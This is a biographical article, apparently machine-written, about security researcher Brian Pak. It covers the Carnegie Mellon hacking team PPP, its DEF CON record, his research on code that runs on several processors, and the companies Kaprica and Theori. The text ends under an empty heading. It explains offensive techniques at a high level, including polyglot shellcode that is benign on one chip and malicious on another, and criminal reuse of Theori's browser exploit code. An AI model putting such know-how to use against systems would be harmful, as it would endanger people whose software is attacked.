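# Brian Pak: from Carnegie Mellon hacking competitions to chief executive of Theori

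## Carnegie Mellon and the founding of a hacking team, 2007 to 2012

Brian Pak (박세준, or Park Se-joon in Korean newspapers) is a security researcher and the chief executive of Theori, a company that attacks its customers' systems, with their permission, to find flaws for them to fix. As a student he captained Carnegie Mellon University's hacking team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), which has since won the contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas more often than any other team. His career has taken him from student contests through two start-ups to AI systems that search for software flaws on their own. When he was a student, that work took a skilled person many hours.

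### Vulnerabilities, exploits and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw. People can legally practise finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits in capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. The organisers hide short strings of text, called flags, in computers or files. Teams score by recovering the flags, which serve only as proof that a player got in.

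Suppose the organisers put up a small program that stores notes. A visitor types a number from 1 to 5 and the program prints that note. Note 0 belongs to the administrator and contains the text "flag{check_both_ends}". The programmer remembered to reject numbers above 5 but forgot to reject those below 1. That missing check is the vulnerability, and typing 0 is the exploit. It prints the flag, which the player pastes into the scoring site for points. Real challenges can take a day or more. Players often have no source code, so they must reverse engineer the program, which means working out what it does from its machine instructions.

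A PPP co-leader told Daub (2013), in *Meet the student hackers behind the 'Plaid Parliament of Pwning'*, that most contests follow one of two formats. In a "Jeopardy" contest, the organisers post a board of puzzles like the one above, each worth points, and the teams solve them at the same time without touching one another's machines. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs the same set of programs on its own server. If the notes program were one of them, each team's copy would hold its own secret note. A quick team would add the missing check to its own copy and type 0 into the other teams' copies before they fixed theirs.

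Speed and network monitoring matter more in attack-defence. Tyler Nighswander, an early PPP member, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the flags at DEF CON change about every five minutes, so a team must keep stealing them to keep scoring. A team can also record the traffic coming into its server, find a rival's exploit in it and use that exploit against other teams. Teams have to keep their programs running, so they can't protect themselves by switching the server off.

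### Student years

In *Meet the Brian Pak*, an interview on Dreamhack, the training site that Theori runs, Pak described how he learned all this. He recalled that around 2005 to 2007 there was little to study from, and most of it circulated among insiders. People kept practice challenges on personal sites, which vanished when the owner got busy or could not pay for hosting, so a challenge saved for later might be gone. He collected what he could and learned by trial and error, and he now considers much of that time wasted.

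He entered his first contests as a freshman, around 2007 and 2008. A CTF every couple of months felt frequent then. Few people published their solutions, so after each contest Pak went back over the challenges, including those he had failed to solve, and hunted for material that would explain them. What drew him was system hacking: inspecting a program's memory with debugging tools and taking control of it at that level. Few players could do it well, and one solved system challenge set a player apart more than several web ones. (Asked what he would study today with only three months to prepare for a job, he chose web security.)

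The contest Pak remembers best was an individual one, held before PPP existed. He described it as more of an initiation or entry test than a formal competition. After several stages of challenges, the finalists played head to head, and Pak came first. He said that was when he felt he "could really do this", and that it made him want to compete on a team. He did not name the organiser or give a date, so the account rests on his word.

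Dreamhack lists two computer science degrees for Pak from Carnegie Mellon, a bachelor's in 2011 and a master's in 2012. A November press release by Carnegie Mellon University (2011) describes Pak as a sophomore, but this is probably a mistake. A freshman in 2007 would normally graduate in 2011, and Pak was publishing research from the university by 2010.

### The founding of the Plaid Parliament of Pwning

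The team began in 2009 around David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who led a computer security research group. According to Nighswander, one of the researchers wanted to play in a CTF, and Brumley first offered to look for a team, then realized that his own group could form one and suggested they do so. They aimed for CSAW, a contest for undergraduates in New York, and needed more players, so Nighswander and one other student joined. Pak was already captain. The other members were a couple more undergraduates and a few graduate students.

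The "pwn" in the team's name is hacker slang for taking over a computer. The "plaid," according to Daub, comes from the scarf worn by the university's mascot, a Scottish terrier.

Accounts of who founded the team differ along company lines. The company history published by Xint, Theori's line of AI security products, credits Pak and Andrew Wesie, who met as computer science students and later started companies together, and leaves out Brumley. Brumley later co-founded another security company, ForAllSecure, whose podcast gives him a central role. In its episode *Inside DEF CON'S Champion CTF Team PPP* (2020), the team forms under Brumley's direction because one of his students wants to compete. In another, *Learn Competitive Hacking with picoCTF*, the host calls Brumley the founder just after a disclaimer that Brumley's company sponsors the programme. USENIX's speaker biography, *David Brumley*,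 describes him as "advisor and a founding member". The university's 2011 release describes him as the team's adviser and does not name a founder.

Nighswander credits Brumley with suggesting the team, and later in the same interview he calls Pak "the founder of PPP". Most likely, Brumley proposed the team and lent it his standing as a professor, while Pak ran it. Wesie's part is harder to establish from sources outside Theori. The 2011 release lists him as a junior, which would make him a first-year student in autumn 2009. Nighswander also remembers a friend called Andrew, presumably Wesie, who was "one of the first people on the team". As they walked across campus, Andrew would recite machine instructions and ask Nighswander what they did.

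CSAW that autumn gave teams eight hours to solve three problems, with no scoreboard. When other teams were named third and second, the PPP players assumed they had missed out, but they had won. The prize was a plaque and, as far as Nighswander could recall, about $500. The win began a long streak, which Tkacik (2016) counted at eight in a row in *Carnegie Mellon's PPP Hacking Team Wins Eighth Straight NYU Cybersecurity Awareness Week*.

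Early on, PPP stood out for how often it competed. Nighswander estimated that it entered twenty or thirty contests a year, while other teams entered perhaps three. Members spent many weekends on contests of 24 or 48 hours, then returned to classes on Monday. South Korea had a livelier contest scene than most countries, and Pak, who spoke Korean, found contests there that his teammates had never heard of and translated the problems as they played. The practice helped at Codegate, the large Korean contest. On its first trip, the team led for part of the 24 hours but lost to a Swedish team in the last thirty minutes. It returned in 2011 and won. Abernaathy, writing for Carnegie Mellon, described eight teams of four in a hotel-style ballroom in Seoul, with some players typing and others asleep, and a prize of 20 million won, then about $18,500.

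Pak's leadership of the team in this period is better documented than who founded it, because some of the evidence comes from a rival university. Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, organised the iCTF, a one-day contest held each December that had grown to nearly 70 universities and some 900 players. PPP won it in 2010, and Vigna (2011) interviewed Pak as the leader of the winning team in *The 2010 International Capture the Flag Competition*. By November 2011 Nighswander was team president, and Pak was one of four other members whom Carnegie Mellon named when PPP won the SecuInside contest in South Korea and $30,000. Nighswander's biography in *講師介紹*, the lecturers' page of the Taiwanese summer school AIS3, dates his captaincy from 2011 to 2013. PPP won its first DEF CON title, the prize for which it is best known, in those years, so Pak had already handed over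 the captaincy.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Brumley researched ways to automate the search for vulnerabilities, which CTF players do largely by hand. Two techniques dominate this field, which also includes Theori's later systems.

Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on altered inputs and watching for a crash. It is fast and takes little computing power, but it is mostly guesswork. Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate the problem with a single line of code that makes a program fail only if its input is the number 10. If the input is 32 bits long, a random guess has one chance in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, of triggering the bug.

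Symbolic execution handles that line immediately. The tool runs the program on an unknown, x, instead of a number. When it reaches the test "is x equal to 10?", it follows both branches and records a condition for each, x = 10 for one and x ≠ 10 for the other. It adds more conditions as it reaches further tests. At the end of a path, it passes the conditions to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying all of them. Those values give a real input that drives the program down that path. Here the solver returns 10, which triggers the bug.

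Each test can double the number of paths, so thirty tests in a row can produce a billion. Symbolic execution therefore covers most branches near the start of a program but struggles further in. Fuzzing follows some paths to their full depth but gets stuck at conditions that are hard to guess. The simplest way to combine them, described in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* (2017), is to fuzz the program briefly to get through the easy paths, then use symbolic execution on the branches that the fuzzer never took.

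Both techniques have an advantage over tools that only read the code because they produce an input that anyone can run to see the program fail. Brumley made this point in ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* (2019), which discusses the 2016 contest where machines attacked and patched software without human help. All seven finalists used fuzzing or symbolic execution, he said, and his company won.

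### One program for three processors

Pak also published research as an undergraduate. *Platform-Independent Programs* (Cha, Pak and colleagues, 2010) examines whether one program can run unchanged on processors with different machine languages. Sang Kil Cha was first author and Pak second, with Richard Lipton of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Brumley as co-authors. They presented the paper in October 2010 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in Chicago.

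A compiled program is a string of bits, and each family of processors decodes the bits by its own rules. The paper dealt with x86 (desktop computers), ARM (phones) and MIPS (routers and DVD players). Analysts tended to assume that a program for one family would be meaningless on another. A few people had built exceptions by hand, all short and simple. Cha and colleagues wanted to produce them automatically and to specification. Given a program b₁ for machine m₁, a program b₂ for machine m₂ and so on, their system had to output a single string b that behaves like b₁ on m₁ and like b₂ on m₂. The original programs could do the same thing or entirely different things.

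The method starts from a header, a short string that each target processor reads as a jump of a different length. For example, an x86 chip reads the four bytes eb 02 00 ea as an instruction to skip ahead 4 bytes, while an ARM chip reads them as an instruction to skip ahead 2,996. The system places x86 code where the first jump lands and ARM code where the second lands, so each chip runs only its own code. For longer programs, the system splits each original into blocks, gives each set of matching blocks a header, and joins the results, correcting every jump so that each processor still follows the order of its own original.

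Finding headers was the hard part. The team first tried all 2^32 four-byte strings, which took several computers several days. They then described the possible headers for each processor as patterns with blanks and looked for overlaps between the patterns, which cut the four-byte search to 0.07 seconds. This search found 66,092 headers that work on both x86 and ARM, about 0.0015% of all four-byte strings. A header for all three processors needs twelve bytes, and finding those patterns took seven hours.

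Of all 32-bit strings, 12.31% decode to valid instructions on x86, ARM and MIPS alike, partly because ARM accepts 90% of them. A defender's scanner therefore cannot simply flag code that happens to be valid on more than one chip.

Pak and his co-authors tested the output on real hardware, including a Nokia N800 tablet, an iPhone and a Silicon Graphics workstation. A program that prints "hello world" ran on all three processor types. They also worked with eight published samples of shellcode, the code that an exploit plants in a program it has broken into. Another program they built was harmless on ARM but a virus on x86. Security analysts who run a suspicious file on one type of processor therefore see only what it does on that type.

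The system could not handle programs that calculate their jump targets while running or that rewrite themselves. The versions of Linux in the tests also would not run a file labelled for another processor, so the "hello world" file needed one byte changed for each machine. That label offers some protection against whole programs but none against shellcode, which enters a program that is already running.

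The paper came out of Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech, and Pak was one of its four authors. An attendee who wrote about the day in *Turing at CCS'10* (2010), a post on the Bristol Cryptography Blog, found it "even more impressive" than a paper on a related theme by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues. Theori now lists Pak's paper among its publications, although the company did not exist until 2016.

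## The DEF CON record, 2010 to 2026

PPP first entered the DEF CON contest in 2010, less than a year after it formed, and did not get past the qualifying round. Nighswander told Darknet Diaries that the team came eleventh or twelfth when only ten went through. The result shocked the players, who usually finished in the top five elsewhere. They had not realised how many professionals played only in DEF CON and a couple of other contests.

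### How the contest works

The qualifying round is an online Jeopardy-style contest held over a weekend in late spring. In 2025, twelve of more than 2,300 teams advanced to the final in Las Vegas, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*. The final used to be bigger, with 24 teams in 2018 and 16 in 2022. Counts of entrants vary widely. For 2024, the university's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Third Straight, Record Eighth Overall DEF CON* (2024) gave 1,742, while The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Ethical Hackers 'MMM Team' ... 3 Consecutive Wins at International Hacking Competition* (2024) gave 263. Perhaps the larger figure includes teams that registered but never solved anything.

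The final is a three-day attack-defence contest. The organisers close the room at night, but players take the programs up to their hotel suites and keep looking for vulnerabilities. According to Nighswander, a team that finds one just before closing time can attack at once, which gives the other teams all night to work out the exploit from the recorded traffic, or wait until morning, when they may have found the same flaw themselves. PPP usually tried a new exploit on weaker teams for about half an hour before using it on the strongest, who were more likely to copy it and use it against PPP.

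Teams also hide their tracks. In PPP's first final, a rival broke into its server and scheduled a command to keep sending out flags. When PPP's players listed the scheduled commands, they saw only a message saying there were none. The rival had put that message in the list after a character that moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the message printed over the command. PPP retaliated by sending the rival's flag-collecting server small compressed files that each unpacked into a gigabyte of zeros, and the server began to fail. PPP finished about seventh.

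Each group of organisers sets its own scoring. In 2018 teams earned points for attack, for defence and for "king of the hill", in which they all work on a shared problem and the best solutions score. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018), the organisers' results page, gives these figures for the top two:

| Team | Attack | Defence | King of the hill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00T | 400.0 | 376.6 | 163.7 | 940 |
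| PPP | 314.3 | 400.0 | 200.0 | 914 |

PPP had the best king-of-the-hill score of all 24 teams and tied with A0E for the best defence. Across those two categories combined, it was about 60 points ahead of DEFKOR00T. But DEFKOR00T stole far more flags, outscored PPP by about 86 points in attack, and won the contest by 26 points.

One problem that year, Doublethink, resembled Pak's undergraduate research. Robert Xiao, then playing for PPP, published a write-up about a single piece of code for eight processor architectures. Pak and his co-authors had produced such code for three architectures in 2010.

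### Nine wins and five second places

The results below come from the organisers, the contest history on DEF CON's website and CTFtime (2013), which collects contest results. Scores are not comparable between years.

| Year | Played as | Place | Score | Winner or runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | PPP | 2nd | – | Samurai |
| 2013 | PPP | 1st | 15,002 | Men in Black Hats, 7,924 |
| 2014 | PPP | 1st | – | – |
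| 2015 | PPP | 2nd | – | DEFKOR |
| 2016 | PPP | 1st | 113,555 | b1o0p, 98,891 |
| 2017 | PPP | 1st | 33,850 | HITCON, 30,631 |
| 2018 | PPP | 2nd | 914 | DEFKOR00T, 940 |
| 2019 | PPP | 1st | – | HITCON⚔BFKinesiS |
| 2020 | PPP | 2nd | 968 | A\*0\*E, 970 |
| 2021 | PPP | 2nd | 825 | Katzebin, 869 |
| 2022 | MMM | 1st | 24,394 | Katzebin |
| 2023 | MMM | 1st | 9,801 | Blue Water, 7,428 |
| 2024 | MMM | 1st | 5,943 | Blue Water |
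| 2025 | MMM | 1st | 976,068 | Blue Water |

Carnegie Mellon lists four second places, leaving out 2012. Theori's *Awards & Achievements* includes that year, and Pak's Dreamhack profile also lists five. Five is probably right, because Nighswander remembers coming second in the final just before PPP's first win. PPP led for two days and into the third, but in the last hour or so the second-placed team overtook it by solving a problem that PPP had not looked at.

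Nighswander blamed the loss on PPP's size. The team had eight people, and he later learned that the winners had about eighty. The podcast's host, Jack Rhysider, added that there was no limit on team size that year, but Routards' *Defcon 20 CTF* (2012), a blog post by a rival team, describes a final of 20 teams with eight players each. Both could be true if the limit applied only to the contest room, since some teams keep players upstairs in hotel rooms. PPP also came second among 303 teams in the 2012 qualifying round, though CTFtime (2012) lists a different winner for that round, Hates Irony.

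In 2016 Mayhem, an automated system built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, played in the final against 14 human teams. It had just won the US defence research agency's contest for such systems. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), the organisers at the time, reported that Mayhem came last, 1,321 points behind the next team, but had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the contest. Nighswander and a couple of teammates had worked with ForAllSecure on Mayhem, and a few days after it won the agency's contest, they won the DEF CON final with PPP.

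Pak's profile also lists five titles at Codegate, the Korean contest, and describes this as a record. Theori's awards page lists only four, from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023. The fifth is probably PPP's 2011 win in Seoul, which Abernaathy described. If so, the total combines a student team's title with four from after Theori was founded.

### Maple Mallard Magistrates

In 2022, after finishing second two years in a row, PPP merged with two other teams for the contest. One was Maple Bacon, the student team of the University of British Columbia (UBC), led by Xiao, who was by then a professor there. The other was Theori's team, The Duck, which had competed on its own since at least June 2020, when it came second of 426 teams in a Korean contest recorded by CTFtime (2020). The three teams called themselves the Maple Mallard Magistrates (MMM). They already knew one another because Xiao and Theori's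 founders were Carnegie Mellon graduates.

Other teams had combined earlier. DEFKOR00T, which beat PPP in 2018, brought together Korea University students and a Georgia Tech team, according to Korea University's *Meet the champions of the 2018 DEFCON CTF 26* (2018).

MMM won at its first attempt, leading at the end of both the first and second days, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Team Wins DEF CON Hacking Competition*. In 2024 it came from behind to win, after standing third at the end of the first day and second at the end of the second. The team exists mainly for DEF CON, and CTFtime lists three to five events a year for it. It came seventh in the 2025 Google contest. PPP and Maple Bacon still enter other contests under their own names.

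The merger put undergraduates on the same team as professional vulnerability researchers, though PPP's members had already kept playing after they graduated. In its report on the 2016 win, Carnegie Mellon University described two of the players, George Hotz and Ricky Zhou, as alumni. Still, Nighswander had been proud of the 2013 win partly because PPP was "a group of kids" while most of the strong teams were professionals, and after 2022 the winning team included professionals too.

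Students seem to have contributed meaningfully to MMM, judging by who received black badges, DEF CON's highest award, which gives its holder free entry for life. The winning team gets eight. In 2025, when about 60 people posed for MMM's team photo, three of the badges went to UBC team members, according to UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025). Aditya Adiraju, a UBC student who played that year, said the club had practised in smaller contests for months to build its skills in reverse engineering and exploitation. MMM also included members from outside the three teams' home institutions, including three doctoral students from Georgia Tech, according to that university.

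### Pak's part in the wins

Organisers publish results by team, so the record above does not show what Pak did in any given year, but he had given up PPP's captaincy before any of the nine wins. Nighswander led the team to its first title in 2013, and Carnegie Mellon University named Zach Wade as one of the captains in 2019. Jay Bosamiya was captain in 2022 and 2023, and Ethan Oh in 2024. In October 2013, Daub described Pak as a developer at a start-up and identified Ryan Goulden, a third-year student, as a co-leader of PPP.

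Being a member of PPP did not guarantee a place in the final either. Schaffhauser (2014) reported in *Carnegie Mellon Team Grabs the Most Flags in DEF CON Competition* that the team had 35 students in 2014 but could send only eight players.

The clearest outside evidence that Pak belonged to a winning roster is from 2024. The Asia Business Daily, citing South Korea's science ministry, reported that MMM had 50 members, including 29 from Theori's squad, The Duck, and named Pak as one of them. The article does not describe what Pak did during the contest. Pak told Dreamhack that he now spends more time running the company than hacking, and that he enters competitions when he can.

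Carnegie Mellon supports Pak's claim to have helped found PPP, calling him and Wesie "PPP founders" in *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins 7th DEF CON Capture the Flag Title* (2023), though it misspells Wesie's name. The university's accounts of MMM describe it as an alliance of three teams and don't credit anyone with founding it.

Several organisations count the same victories as their own. Carnegie Mellon adds MMM's four titles to PPP's five, and UBC announced its own fourth win in a 2025 headline. In Korea, the science ministry credited Best of the Best, its training programme for young security specialists, where Pak is a lead mentor. By 2024 the ministry counted five DEF CON wins for people from the programme, including those of 2015 and 2018, when Korean teams beat PPP into second place. It credited the programme again a year later, in The Asia Business Daily's *Korean White Hat Hacker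 Teams Win Again at DEF CON International Hacking*.

Theori's list of awards goes back to 2012, four years before the company existed. The early results belong to PPP, some of whose members later worked at Theori. Xint advertises its product as the work of "the team behind 9 DEF CON CTF championships", although it credits the alliance with the last four in the company history on the same page. Pak's profile has "9-time champions", and the plural is accurate because the nine wins were by teams that Pak helped to start or whose players Pak employs. The published results don't show how many of those finals Pak played in.

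### From players to organisers

MMM nearly lost its last final, in 2025, to a team with an AI system. The contest included LiveCTF, a side event in which each team sends its best player to solve problems head to head. Blue Water brought an AI tool built for the competition, and it beat every human and earned the team many points. MMM had led after the first day, but by Saturday night nobody could tell who would win. Xiao said that many players did not sleep as they worked on their exploits and patches. MMM won on Sunday.

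A machine came last in the main contest in 2016. When DEF CON announced the next organisers, it called what happened in 2025 "an exciting novelty" and said it expected this to be the norm in 2026. The new organisers, who came largely from MMM, took the name Benevolent Bureau of Birds and won a fixed four-year term through competitive bidding. They now write the problems for both the qualifying round and the final.

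For the qualifying round in May 2026, the Birds allowed players to use AI as long as people led the work, and teams declared which AI policy they followed. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes how the round went for a Brazilian team of about 73 people, which came 28th out of 686. One problem consisted of photographs of paper strips covered in digits. The digits were network messages, a joke about an old April Fools' proposal to send internet traffic by pigeon. The players spent much of the night typing them out, but they still needed an administrator's eight-character login code, which was not on the strips and had about 4.3 billion possible values.

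However, each message carried a checksum, a number computed from all its contents, so the players could rule out any code that produced the wrong number. This required every other character to be right, and the date was also missing. Two people guessed the date wrong. Then a player asked an AI agent to work it out from the timestamps on other messages. With the right date, few enough codes remained to test, and one of them worked.

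Agents were less useful on a problem about a radio recording. One found a neat pattern in the signal that misled the team for a while, and others tried many ways to decode the recording without success.

Some people in the field doubt that contests can survive this. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* calls the 2025 final an "early warning shot". It argues that competitors now do better by giving a problem to a language model than by attempting it themselves, so problem writers have little reason to make their problems instructive.

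The first final under the Birds took place in August 2026. Blue Water won with 578,103 points, after three years in second place, and 0x4b52 came second with 454,797. According to Georgia Tech, teams played for about seven hours on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third, and could keep working overnight. They had to defend a copy of the 1994 web browser Netscape Navigator and write programs in a language made of bird emoji. Under a new "rebate" rule, a team that lost points when its flag was stolen could recover some of them by finding the flag in its recorded traffic. Blue Water drew on six teams. Its roster included Yong Hwi Jin, a Georgia Tech doctoral student who appears to be the same Jin who had won with MMM the year before.

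Accounts of the Birds' membership differ on whether Theori takes part. Georgia Tech describes them as the group that played as MMM, including The Duck. UBC Computer Science's *UBC competitive hacking team to organize this year's top-tier cybersecurity competition* describes more than 30 students and alumni of UBC and Carnegie Mellon, without mentioning Theori. Xiao and a UBC graduate, Jamie Polintan, led the bid. Neither account names Pak. As a Carnegie Mellon graduate, he could be one of those alumni, but nothing published by UBC, Georgia Tech or DEF CON about the new organisers gives him a role.

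## Two companies: Kaprica Security and Theori, 2011 to 2024

Pak's first company, Kaprica Security, was founded in 2011, while he was still a student. Its founders came from Carnegie Mellon and the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and Pak was a founding member and developer. In October 2013 the company, in Reston, Virginia, had eight people, and Daub reported that five of them had started out on PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team.

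Wellfound's *Kaprica Security*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists three founders but not Pak: Andrew Wesie, Hudson Thrift and Doug Britton, the chief executive. Daub is probably more reliable on this, because Daub wrote about Pak while Pak worked at Kaprica, and Wellfound may list only founders who have accounts on the site.

### A charger that scanned phones

Kaprica's best-known product was the Skorpion, a charger that checked an Android phone for malicious software while charging it. An ordinary security app runs on the phone and relies on the operating system to list the phone's files. Malware that has taken over the operating system can leave its files off that list. The rival that hid a scheduled command on PPP's server at DEF CON had used a crude version of this trick.

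The Skorpion was a separate device that read the operating system's files directly. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Skorpion smartphone charger lights up if your phone contains malware* (2013), Kaprica promised a first result in as little as two minutes and a deep scan for malicious changes to the operating system in six minutes. If the charger found a problem, a red light came on, and the owner could deal with it by hand or let the charger clean up the files. A company that gave Skorpions to its staff could follow the results on a dashboard.

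Xuxian Jiang of North Carolina State University pointed out that the charger did not monitor the phone while its owner made calls or used apps, which is when malware can arrive. A phone infected in the morning could leak data all day before anyone plugged it in. The Skorpion also received its updated virus definitions through the phone's internet connection, so it depended in part on the device it was inspecting.

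The Skorpion charger was in pre-production in 2013. Kaprica had raised $100,000 to develop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Skorpion Charger Hopes to Take the Sting Out of Android Malware* named the phone accessory maker Belkin as the distributor, but the charger had no price or release date yet. Kaprica still listed Skorpion among its products in 2016.

The author biography *Brian Pak*, on the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, credits Pak with "inventing and patenting" the charger. Daub's article supports a smaller claim, that Pak was a developer at the company that built the prototype. Kaprica's description mentions patents on its products but doesn't name the inventors.

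### Army vehicles and a sale to Samsung

The Blockworks biography also mentions research projects with DARPA, the US defence research agency. Kaprica won one of these contracts in December 2014, a one-year, $270,000 award to work with the software company Galois on the security of military vehicles and connected cars. ASDNews' *Kaprica Security Chosen by DARPA To Help Improve Vehicle Security* (2014) links the work to RunSafe, a Kaprica product meant to protect vehicle software from attackers who exploit its vulnerabilities, with no need for extensive rewriting. This appeals to carmakers and armies, which keep vehicles for many years and can't easily replace the code in them.

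The announcement quotes Britton and does not mention Pak. Theori later also did research for DARPA, so the biography could refer to work at either company.

Kaprica's commercial success came from a third product, Tachyon, which organisations used to configure their employees' phones. Its users included US federal law enforcement, the Department of Defense and hospital systems. Samsung Electronics bought Tachyon for an undisclosed sum in October 2016 to build into Knox, its mobile security platform, according to *Kaprica Security’s Tachyon Software Acquired by Samsung Electronics* (2016), a press release from 202 Partners, Kaprica's sales consultants. Wellfound lists Kaprica itself as acquired that month, but this is probably a mistake, because WilmerHale (2016), the law firm that advised Kaprica on the deal, also describes a purchase of the Tachyon software, and 202 Partners planned to keep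 working with Kaprica afterwards. The vehicle work continued at RunSafe Security, which people from Kaprica had founded in 2015.

By then Pak and Wesie had been running their own company for months. Neither the press release nor the law firm's notice mentions Pak having a role in the sale.

### Theori and what it sold

Theori Inc. dates from January 2016, according to the timeline on its website. Pak became chief executive and Wesie chief technology officer. They set up the company in Austin, Texas, where Kaprica also had an office.

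The business was offensive security, which means attacking customers' systems with their permission. Suppose a bank hires such a firm to test its phone app. The testers open two accounts, log in to the first and request a statement. The app sends the account number to the bank's server, so the testers replace it with the number of the second account. If the server returns the second account's statement, it is not checking that the account belongs to the person logged in, and any customer could read any other customer's statements. The testers write down the steps, suggest a fix and test again after the bank has made the change.

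Theori's early *About Us* page described the company as a "young cybersecurity R&D startup" and listed its services as consulting, penetration testing and government research contracts. It said the company's expertise ranged "from vulnerability research to automotive security". Automotive security was Kaprica's field, so Theori's founders seem to have brought some of that experience with them. The page also advertised five DEF CON wins, which were PPP's.

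### Browser research and its misuse

Theori became known early on for its research on web browsers. It published some of this research as proofs of concept, which are working exploits that demonstrate a vulnerability, and criminals twice used that code.

On January 4, 2017, Theori released a proof of concept for two vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Edge browser. Two days later, a French researcher known as Kafeine saw it in Sundown, an exploit kit. Criminals use these packages of ready-made exploits to attack people's browsers when they visit a web page. SecurityWeek's *Edge Exploits Added to Sundown EK* reported that the attackers were using it to install the malware ZLoader. In the summer of 2016, the developers of another kit, Neutrino, had also adapted Theori's code for an earlier Microsoft vulnerability. Three more kits eventually added that exploit.

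Natalie Silvanovich, not Theori, had discovered the Edge flaws. She worked at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, and had reported the flaws privately to Microsoft, which released a fix on November 8, 2016. Anyone who installed the update in the following eight weeks was safe from the published code.

The release still helped criminals attack everyone else. Kafeine said that exploit kits had gone nearly six months without a new exploit, perhaps because exploits had become harder to write or because the people who used to supply them had stopped. Theori's code gave Sundown's operators a working one. According to a news report republished by Vulners, a vulnerability database, Theori did not answer a request for comment in time for publication. Both reports credit the code to the company without naming the people who wrote it.

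Pak did browser research himself. In the Dreamhack interview, he recalled finding a vulnerability that inspired him to write a contest problem about the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. He said this was nearly ten years earlier, which would be around the time Theori started. Few contests had browser problems then, and players found this one very hard. Pak wanted to show them that attacking a browser was not fundamentally different from the system hacking they already knew. He thinks the problem would seem easier today.

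### Austin and Seoul

Theori consists of two companies. Theori Inc., the American one, is in Austin. Theori Korea followed in September 2017 and has its office in Gangnam, a business district of Seoul. Theori's early "About Us" page listed Austin as the main office, in a suite on Congress Avenue, and Seoul as the Korea branch.

The balance appears to have since shifted towards South Korea. Theori's careers page now lists a post office box in Austin and the ninth floor of a building in Gangnam, Seoul. It also offers staff a "military service exemption", which seems to refer to a South Korean scheme that lets some men work for approved companies instead of doing ordinary military service. Most of the partners and customers Theori has announced since 2017 are Korean too. Some staff may work from home in Texas, but the main physical office appears to be in Seoul.

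This probably explains why some sources list the headquarters as Austin, the location of the original company and its "main office", and others as Seoul, where most of the visible business takes place.

### The 2022 investment

Naver, the South Korean internet company, invested in Theori in September 2018. In June 2022, Theori raised a much larger round of 20 billion won, or about $15.5 million, led by K2G, an investment firm in Silicon Valley. Maeil Business Newspaper's *US cybersecurity startup Theori cofounded by a Korean draws funding* also lists Hana Bank and Dunamu, which operates a cryptocurrency exchange, among the investors. Theori calls this a seed round, a term that usually means a company's first substantial outside money, although Theori was six years old and had already taken money from Naver.

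The newspaper reported that Theori had by then carried out more than 100 projects for 50 large firms, figures that probably came from the company. Its clients included Google, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Naver and Kakao. Online financial firms such as KakaoBank and Toss used Theori's security products, and the games companies Nexon, NCSoft and Krafton used its anti-hacking programs. Theori had also done joint research with DARPA and South Korea's defence ministry.

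Two of the investors, Naver and Dunamu, were also customers. They could judge the company's work before or while they owned part of it, but their stake means their names on the client list are not entirely independent endorsements.

Theori planned to spend the money on expansion, on training people for advanced consulting, and on an automated security service that it could sell online at lower prices. A consultancy can take on more work only by finding more experts, who are scarce. Theori had also been trying to sell products since at least 2019, when it launched a database of security threats called Fermium-252. In 2021 it added PatchDay, where companies offer rewards to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Pak has talked most about another product, the training site Dreamhack.

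### Dreamhack

Dreamhack opened in April 2020. It offers courses and practice challenges in one place, something Pak had lacked as a student. He started it with a colleague who goes by meu. He recalled that they gave little thought to revenue and felt that someone needed to do it.

People in the field knew before the launch that Theori was building Dreamhack, a training site, and the attention made Pak worry that expectations would be high and then nobody would use it. The company therefore limited the trial to about 100 people, and he was nervous about filling even those places. They filled, the number grew to 200, and a waiting list formed. Pak said this was when he realised how many people in Korea wanted to study security. He calls Dreamhack Theori's first product, although by the company's timeline Fermium-252 came out eleven months earlier.

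By March 2024 the site had more than 44,000 members, according to Theori (2024), which describes it as the largest security education platform in Korea. That month Theori signed an agreement with Kookmin University in Seoul that let students earn academic credit for Dreamhack courses, including ones on system hacking, reverse engineering and the small computers inside machines such as cars. The partners planned to extend the scheme to several other universities.

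In May 2025 Theori introduced paid subscriptions for individuals on Dreamhack, its security training site. In an interview with Dreamhack, Pak called this decision his hardest moment as chief executive. The site was meant to make security easier to enter, and a fee could keep beginners out. He said the team debated this at length. He decided that a site that could not support itself would not last long enough to train anyone, and that steady income would pay for better courses, challenges and support.

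The argument is reasonable, but Theori could earn money from companies as well as from individual subscriptions. It had been selling a corporate version, Dreamhack Enterprise, since June 2021, and had trained staff at LG Electronics, LG CNS, Dunamu and Woowa Brothers. Pak did not say how much this brought in or whether it could have kept the site free for individuals. He also did not say how many members left or began to pay after the change.

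Dreamhack also benefits Theori indirectly by training the kind of people the company hires. Pak wrote or chose some of its material, including web challenges based on published vulnerabilities and cases he had seen in security assessments. He wanted players to understand the mistake that led to each flaw, because programmers keep making the same mistakes.

### Whom Pak hires

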